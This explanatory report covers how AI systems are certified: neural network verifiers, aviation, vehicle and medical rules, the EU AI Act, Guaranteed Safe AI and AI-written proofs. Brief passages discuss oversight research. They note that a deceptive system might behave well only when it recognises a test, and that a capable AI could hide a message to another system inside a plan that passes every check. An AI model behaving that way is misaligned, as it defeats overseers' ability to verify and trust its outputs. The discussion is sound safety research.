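Wehbe and Bak built the verifier Vibecheck with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the established methods, including zonotopes and star sets, with a branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new". In 2026 Vibecheck received no penalties, whereas α,β-CROWN received one and NeuralSAT 94, so human authorship evidently does not guarantee a correct verifier.

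Still, a record with no false proofs is weaker evidence than it looks. A verifier can give a false proof only if the property is false and it fails to find a counterexample. Comparing Vibecheck's results with α,β-CROWN's suggests at least 22 such cases: 14 with traffic signs, six in SoundnessBench and two with malware detectors. Vibecheck correctly left all of them undecided. Even if they were a random sample, this would show with 95% confidence only that it gives a false proof in less than about 13% of such cases. But they aren't a random sample, and a bug may affect only one type of layer.

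Many of the benchmarks also date from earlier years, so developers can compare a new tool against published results. VNN-COMP limits this advantage by asking benchmark designers to generate problems from a random seed, but the networks often stay the same. Bak is also one of the competition's two general chairs. The results and scoring scripts are public, so this doesn't suggest impropriety, but a test by people unconnected with the tool would be more convincing.

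For now, a company could use Vibecheck to look for counterexamples without trusting it, because each counterexample is easy to check. Before relying on one of its proofs for a safety-critical component, the company should at least confirm the result with a verifier that doesn't share Vibecheck's code. If Vibecheck produced proofs that an independent checker could verify, it would hardly matter that an AI model had written most of the tool.

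## What do regulators accept as certification?

When an aviation authority or a medical regulator certifies a product that contains software, it usually judges a body of evidence, such as requirements, test results, analyses of possible failures and records of how the developers worked. Regulators rarely ask for a mathematical proof of what the product will do. A proof or a statistical bound can be part of the evidence, but somebody still has to argue that the evidence as a whole shows the product is safe to use.

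### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some property when used for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Engineers call it a safety case if the property is safety. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

Suppose the shop wants its refund network to pay customers without a staff member checking each payout. A short assurance case might look like this:

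| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Overpayments will cost at most about $500,000 next year. |
| Argument | The cost is the number of overpayments times their size. With a million requests, a rate of 0.1% gives 1,000 overpayments, and none can exceed $500. |
| Evidence | A proof that the cap on the network's output works. A random sample of 3,000 requests with no overpayment, which supports the 0.1% at 95% confidence. |
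| Gap | The sample contains no electronics, which the shop began to sell in January. Staff will approve those refunds until there is a sample for them. |

The proof and the sample support different steps, so neither is enough alone. An assessor can challenge any row, for example by asking who decided what counts as an overpayment.

Assurance cases are weak because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is acceptable. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

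### Why the aviation standard doesn't fit trained weights

US and European aviation authorities accept DO-178C as the standard for software on aircraft. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Most objectives concern the development work, including whether every line of code traces back to a requirement and whether the tests exercised all of the code. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with proofs.

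For the written refund component, both checks are informative. The condition `x ≤ 500` traces to the $500 limit, and a line that traced to no requirement would be suspicious. Requests for $50 and $600 are enough to run both branches. If a third branch never ran during testing, either a test case would be missing or the branch would have no purpose.

Neither check works on the trained version. Nobody can name the requirement that a particular weight serves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. One request for $50 uses all 2,801 of the refund network's adjustable numbers, but the tester learns almost nothing from it about how the network will handle the next request.

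The industry's answer is the W-shaped process. Conventional development has the shape of a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds another V for the learning:

1. State what the component must do, at what level of performance and under which operating conditions.
2. Collect data that cover those conditions, check the labels, and keep the test data separate.
3. Train the model, then measure its performance and robustness on the separate data.
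4. Convert the model into the software that will run on the aircraft, and check that it still behaves like the trained model.
5. Install it and test the whole system against the original requirements.

The check after conversion matters because the aircraft's computer may use different arithmetic from the powerful machines developers train on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the whole body of work "learning assurance". One of its objectives is to provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning how well results on the test data carry over to new inputs.

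### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under human oversight (Level 2). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent.

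The technical standard is also late. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target date of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition covers only models that are trained on labelled data and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B, so a network whose failure could bring down an aircraft has no agreed route to approval.

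In the meantime, regulators decide case by case. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. They chose it because it is only level D and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a document explaining how such evidence could meet the existing rules.

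Formal methods are one possible kind of evidence. In 2023, EASA and Collins published a joint report on applying formal methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They concluded that formal methods can support some of EASA's objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to handle larger models. They did not recommend a particular tool.

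A developer who uses a verifier may also have to show that the verifier is trustworthy, a process called tool qualification in aviation. DO-178C requires this only if the tool replaces or reduces some other check and nobody verifies its output. EASA (2026) suggests a similar principle for AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. Qualification would probably be easier if an independent program could check the verifier's proofs, because the developer could concentrate on justifying the much simpler checker.

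### Operating conditions for road vehicles

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires an independently assessed safety case but sets no pass mark, such as a minimum number of test miles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also requires an assurance argument.

Both depend on stated operating conditions. A company might claim that its car detects pedestrians within 50 metres, in daylight, on dry roads in one city. This claim is much easier to support than one about all roads and weather, and data from other cities can't refute it. But the car has to detect when it is leaving those conditions and stop safely or hand over control. If rain starts, the passengers' safety depends on whatever detects the rain, so the case needs evidence about that component too.

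The claim must also specify what counts as success. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) points out that a system for recognising people in a vehicle's danger zone, for example, needs an exact definition of which people it has to recognise. The measured detection rate depends on whether a person half hidden by a parked van counts.

These standards are not laws by themselves. In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and don't need approval before sale. In the EU, a vehicle needs type approval from an authority. Flaherty explains in *Getting to trust AI* that the EU's AI Act doesn't apply directly to systems under these approval rules, although revisions to the rules are due to add the Act's requirements.

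### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for any change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining impractical. In 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

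Suppose a company sells software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its plan might cover retraining on images from new scanners. The protocol could require a test on 2,000 images from patients whose data wasn't used in training, with a lower 95% confidence limit of at least 90% on the share of pneumonia cases found and no loss of accuracy on older scanners. The company can release the retrained model without a new submission if it passes, but otherwise has to keep the old version. Detecting tuberculosis as well would be a new intended use, so the plan wouldn't cover it.

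The FDA approves a set of possible future models without seeing any of them. This is reasonable only if the tests in the protocol are strong, because they are the last check before patients are affected. A company that frequently retrains its model needs stricter tests each time, as with the shop's monthly certification.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act gives no figure for either, but the provider has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

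Before selling such a system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, providers do this themselves. They check their quality management and technical documentation, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside assessment under other laws, such as many medical devices.

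Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues wrote in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (September 2025) that the standards were still being developed and that no detailed assessment scheme existed. The European Commission then proposed starting the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that standards or other aids were available. According to Mandarà and Gogni in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, Parliament accepted a delay but objected to tying the start date to this confirmation.

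The Council gave final approval to the amending law, known as the Omnibus, in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Providers who wait for complete standards before collecting evidence could run out of time.

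The standards may still leave open how many failures are acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major regulatory framework states acceptable risk as a number. It proposes that an authority set a maximum failure probability and a range of input changes, and that the developer then test statistically whether the system stays within that maximum across the range. Its worked example is an emergency braking system. It would be easier to show that a system had failed such a test than that it was not "appropriate". But the authority would have to defend its number in public, which may be one reason legislators avoided giving one.

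### TÜV Austria's test and York's guidance

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, already certifies AI systems by their measured performance. Schweighofer and colleagues describe three requirements: a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a test on independent random samples from that domain.

The definition has to say how to draw the samples, because the sampling method can change what a score means. In one example, a system looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, it could score 80% while misjudging every red part. On a sample with equal numbers of each colour, it would have to judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to score 80%.

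The test then allows for luck. Suppose the system has to be right more than 90% of the time, and it gets 94 of 100 parts right. A system that is right exactly 90% of the time would do at least this well in 11.7% of such tests, so the system fails at the usual 5% level. With 188 right out of 200, the score is still 94%, but the probability falls to 3.2% and the system passes. With 100 parts, it would have needed 96 right.

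Schweighofer and colleagues recommend stricter tests when a system has several requirements. This is more cautious than necessary if the certificate requires the system to pass every test. A system that doesn't meet one of the requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests.

A harder problem is that people can interpret the domain definition differently because it is ordinary text. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a standard from product liability law and ask how an average informed user would understand the definition. This standard may settle a dispute in court, but two auditors applying it could still draw different samples.

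Under the University of York's AMLAS guidance, one of the inputs to ED-324, developers build an assurance case for a learned component in stages, from safety requirements to deployment. For verification, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence covering all defined operating scenarios. Developers can provide this evidence by testing the model on data kept separate from the training data or by analysing the model itself, which would include proofs.

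A random sample of 3,000 street images might not include a child in fog. Under York's guidance, developers would have to test that case if they had defined it as a scenario. But results from chosen scenarios don't give an overall failure rate unless someone knows how common each scenario is. It would make sense to test a pedestrian detector on both a random sample and chosen scenarios.

### Process evidence or behavioural evidence?

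Much of the evidence that DO-178C and the AI Act require is about the development process. The best argument for this kind of evidence is that tests can't demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation requires. Authorities rely on disciplined development to make serious errors unlikely, and decades of flight experience support this approach for conventional software.

Process evidence can also reveal that a test result is invalid. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the first version of a study on detecting pneumonia, which used 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers had split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and the validation data, and the model could do well by recognising patients. Its performance fell after they corrected the split. A reviewer could have found the error by checking how the researchers split the data, but not from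 the original score alone.

However, a team can follow every step and still produce a bad network, because records of training don't show what the weights do. Kumar's earthquake model came from a widely used training program and still failed all four of its specifications. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a related concern about ED-324, which it thinks emphasises development over evaluating the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them.

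The FAA's objection seems right for low-risk functions such as altitude advice. A few thousand independent tests can support a useful limit on the failure rate there, and process evidence is needed mainly to show that the tests were fair. For level A functions, tests can't show that failures are as rare as required, and there is no long record linking good training practice to rare failures. Unless a proof or a simpler component can cover the dangerous cases, regulators have good reason to keep learned components out of those functions for now.

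## Can formal guarantees reach general-purpose AI?

Proofs about the weights of language models stop at around the size of GPT-2, so a guarantee for a general-purpose model probably has to come from somewhere else. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose checking what an AI system would do to the world around it. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

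- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model

The evidence can be a full proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier can check the system's outputs one at a time, so nobody has to understand how the system produced them. Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't justify high confidence in very capable systems, partly because a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

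### A power grid in three parts

Suppose an AI system plans a region's electricity supply and issues a new plan every five minutes. The world model could state that demand changes by at most 30 megawatts (MW) in five minutes, and that at most one power plant fails in that time, which removes at most 50 MW. This doesn't predict demand. It describes a set of possible futures, and the verifier has to cover all of them. The safety specification could be "supply never falls short of demand". (A real one would also limit the load on each line and the frequency of the current.)

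The verifier then calculates the worst-case gap, which is 30 + 50 = 80 MW. A plan that meets current demand and keeps 80 MW of battery power in reserve satisfies the specification in every future the model allows. If the AI system proposes a plan with only 60 MW in reserve, the verifier rejects it and the operator's conventional planning program takes over. The verifier also has to check that a safe plan will still be available five minutes later, since covering one failure could drain the batteries needed for the next.

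The guarantee depends on the model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe over *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A year has 105,120 five-minute steps, so if ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is about 90%. To support that ε with 95% confidence, the operator would need about three million steps of records without an exception. That is more than 28 years of data, and the grid had far fewer solar panels back then.

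Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A neural network trained to simulate the grid would be at Level 1 out of 5, and a causal model that experts have fully audited would be at Level 3. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned models predict well from patterns in data but don't usually represent the limits of their own uncertainty or what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A learned grid model might correctly predict high demand on cold evenings but be a poor guide to what happens when the operator disconnects a line.

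### Dickson's objections

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers the proposal's critics, mainly Andrew Dickson, who wrote the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk on the subject.

Dickson's main objection is that any proof will apply to a severely simplified picture of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. The reply is that a model can be true without being exact. For example, "Demand changes by at most 30 MW" can be true even if nobody can predict demand. A monitor can also compare the model with incoming measurements and switch to a backup controller if they disagree.

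This answers the objection in principle, but it leaves open whether anyone can find limits that are both true and tight enough to be useful. If the operator could rule out only changes above 500 MW, every plan would need 550 MW in reserve, which might cost too much. The reply recommends the approach for problems with well-understood science, such as controlling electrical grids. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. On a grid it mostly does, because the combined demand of a million households is fairly predictable even though nobody knows when any one of them will boil a kettle. An attacker who switched on a million hacked heaters at once would still violate the model's assumptions.

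Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world needs detailed data on its current state, which nobody can collect for most threats. The reply to this argument is convincing, because only exact predictions need exact data. If the grid's meters can be wrong by 10 MW, the verifier can require another 10 MW in reserve.

Another objection is that guarantees about the physical world will be rough estimates at best, or will hold only for short periods. The two sides disagree less about estimates than it seems, since Dickson accepts that formal models can give rough failure rates, and the proposal allows limits on probability as well as proofs. Short-term guarantees are enough for the grid, because each plan lasts only five minutes and the verifier checks that a safe state is still within reach.

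They disagree more sharply about biology. One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that approves a DNA sequence for manufacture only if the risk of harm is below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. The reply argues that, to show a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This check would reject some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover a sequence that codes for a toxin or a virus that attacks wheat. The reply concedes that the wider defence system it describes is beyond current capabilities.

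Dickson doubts that AI will help in time. The essay accepts that AI can find proofs, but argues that building the model and the specification is harder, and that an AI capable of this may already be too dangerous. According to the reply, AI assistants will suggest parts of a model and point out surprising cases, while people audit the result. Whether AI will help in time remains in dispute, as does how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Cryptographic signatures can link a proof to a particular system, but the reply agrees that people would also have to trust the hardware.

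### Does the difficulty only move?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, argues that even a model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for current verifiers. This is a good reason not to attempt a proof about the weights, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that checks only the plans.

The more serious objection is that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so others can check them.

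Hatfield-Dodds's description is accurate for the grid. The proof is one addition, and nearly all the work goes into justifying the 30 and the 50. Writing the numbers down still helps, because an engineer can compare them with past records and a monitor can raise an alarm when demand moves by 31 MW. Where nobody can supply such numbers, the formal version adds little to an ordinary threat analysis.

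The talk also criticises the idea of using AI only to develop verified software and tools, instead of building generally capable systems. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent, since a user can ask it for the best next action, carry that out and ask again. The reply argues that many narrow applications could together address a wide range of problems, though it doesn't claim to solve every problem with AI. It also argues that securing power, water and software would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. A proof can't settle whether companies would accept such restrictions while their competitors don't, because that depends on their incentives.

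A capable AI could also hide something, such as a message to another system, in a plan that passes every check. The proposed remedy is to require a second proof that no other plan meets the requirements. The AI can then only submit that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. For the grid, the specification would have to single out one plan, such as the cheapest, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

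### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, had separate tracks for mathematical tools, specialised AI that could use them, and applications. It aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", like the verifier in the grid example.

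ARIA dropped the specialised AI track in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the track was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's money, and ARIA would probably have selected no team. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools track instead.

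ARIA later cancelled its planned second funding call for physical applications as well. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but rapid progress proved this wrong. Projects from the first call continue, including one on supply chains for medicines.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, then took over as director. In a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building an open-source toolkit to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in parallel, while people focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

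Cybersecurity comes first. HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, showed that verified components in real systems, including a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with system size, and Ammann hopes AI can change this. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet. ARIA invited proposals until 1 July 2026 from teams that would build verified components and teams that would try to break them.

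Balancing an energy grid is still a possible use. For a grid controlled by a neural network, the thesis suggests training a second network to produce a candidate certificate, such as a Lyapunov function. The programme ends in 2027, and because ARIA cancelled the second round of physical applications, it may provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper can safely control a grid.

### Certifying what an AI produces

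The new focus on software relies on an older idea. In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula proposed that a program from an untrusted source should come with a proof that it is safe to run. This is known as proof-carrying code:

1. The user publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's computer works out what has to be proved about this particular program, and checks that the proof does so.
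4. The computer runs the program only if the check succeeds.

Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is usually quick. The user doesn't have to trust the producer, because if someone tampers with the program, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy. The producer can therefore be an AI model. The shop could let any model rewrite its refund component if the new version came with a proof that 0 ≤ *y* ≤ min(*p*, 500).

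Language models have become much better at helping to verify programs. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could supply the hints that the Dafny verifier needs to complete a proof. The best model succeeded on 68% of more than 750 programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that success on pure Dafny verification had reached 96% by September 2025.

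Bursuc and colleagues also gave models only a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Each language had its own set of problems, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. But Dafny's solver fills in many proof steps automatically, which probably explains part of the gap.

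The Lean figure may already be out of date. *VERINA* (2025) introduced 189 programming problems in Lean, and the company Harmonic has since claimed a 96.8% success rate, according to an entry in the reference list of *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). Results also vary widely between models. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six open-weight models one attempt at each of 100 theorems. The best model proved 12, and three proved none.

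Larger projects are harder for AI models to verify. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 proof tasks from real Lean projects and found that they failed more often when a proof depended on many definitions elsewhere in the project. *Vero* (2026) asked agents to build and prove 43 whole projects, and concluded that agents struggle more with organising a project than with individual proofs.

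### Who writes the specification?

These tests mostly supply the specification, whereas a real user typically has only a description in ordinary language. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, studied this with 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, for which they had constructed formal specifications and proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the problems unaided and 95.1% when it received a correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. (Ma and colleagues also report that 51% of the specifications from resolved problems and 92% of those from unresolved ones failed the audit. That would mean fewer than half passed, so the figures presumably come from different sets or criteria.)

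Most of the faulty specifications covered only part of the requirement. In one of the 500 problems, a plotting program cut off the top of a histogram. The correct specification requires the frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. If a model wrote only the first condition, a frame far larger than necessary would satisfy it, and the proof would still be valid.

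Ordinary tests also miss errors, and about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input. In this study, even a proof with a good specification relies on assumptions. Ma and colleagues use axioms to describe the existing functions that a fix calls, and they check these axioms with random inputs. The proofs are also about a version of the fix written in a verification language, and only tests and AI auditors connect that version to the Python code.

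A similar gap appears when language models describe whole systems. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), GPT-5 wrote 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. All 26 had correct syntax, but only seven passed the model checker.

These results support Dickson's view that proofs are easier to automate than specifications. Specification is less difficult when there is already something to specify against, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating a program from C into Rust. The main requirement is that the new program behave like the old one, so the old program serves as the specification, though someone still has to decide which of its bugs to keep.

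### Checking a computation and checking the world

Most answers from a language model aren't programs. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) extends the idea to the steps around a model, such as searching documents, comparing claims and calling tools. It covers only computational verification, which establishes that a stated calculation on the pipeline's data gave the claimed result. It does not cover semantic verification, which would establish that an answer is correct.

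Suppose a medical assistant recommends a drug and splits its answer into separate claims. One claim is that the patient's kidney function is within the range the drug allows, but the official label the assistant retrieved contradicts this. A score that counts only supporting evidence could still be 95%. Koomullil's method also counts contradictions, and a proof in Lean guarantees that the system withholds any answer whose share of contradicted claims exceeds a set limit.

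The proof covers the counting and the limit. Another AI model decides whether a document contradicts a claim, and the certificate lists this judgement as an assumption. If the label is wrong, or the model misreads it, the certificate is still valid but the answer may harm the patient.

In a test with planted contradictions, the method caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity wrongly blocked at least 26.6% of answers when set to catch them all. Koomullil revised the protocol several times before this run, so an independent replication would be useful. In another test, Lean-checked conditions on an agent's actions stopped 67% of planted unsafe actions, short of the 95% target, while a list of banned patterns stopped 28%. The proofs were sound, but the conditions didn't describe all the unsafe actions.

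### Which uses this covers

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an agenda from October 2026, recommends verifying the parts of a system whose correctness can be stated most precisely. Engineers would verify the interfaces around a large model, the translations between data formats, and the code and specifications the model generates, rather than try to prove the model itself correct. An independent program would check whatever the model proposes. If the developer replaces the model, much of the existing proof can remain valid if the new model meets the same contracts.

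Formal checking covers a substantial part of what people use general-purpose AI for. A checker can accept or reject a mathematical proof, a program with a formal specification, a change to an access policy, or a delivery schedule with fixed constraints. It can also limit an agent's actions if they all pass through a verified interface. In each case, someone has to write down what counts as acceptable before the model starts.

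Formal guarantees mostly don't cover open-ended advice, teaching, negotiation or other work whose value depends on how a particular person responds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI doctor whose specification requires a precise diagnosis and effective treatment. That specification describes what patients want, but not in terms a verifier can compute. The reply to the critics concedes that chatbots have the same problem, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety.

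Parts of an answer can still be certified. If a customer asks whether to pay off a mortgage early, a program can prove that the answer's figure for interest saved is correct for the stated rate and balance, but not that the customer won't need the money next year.
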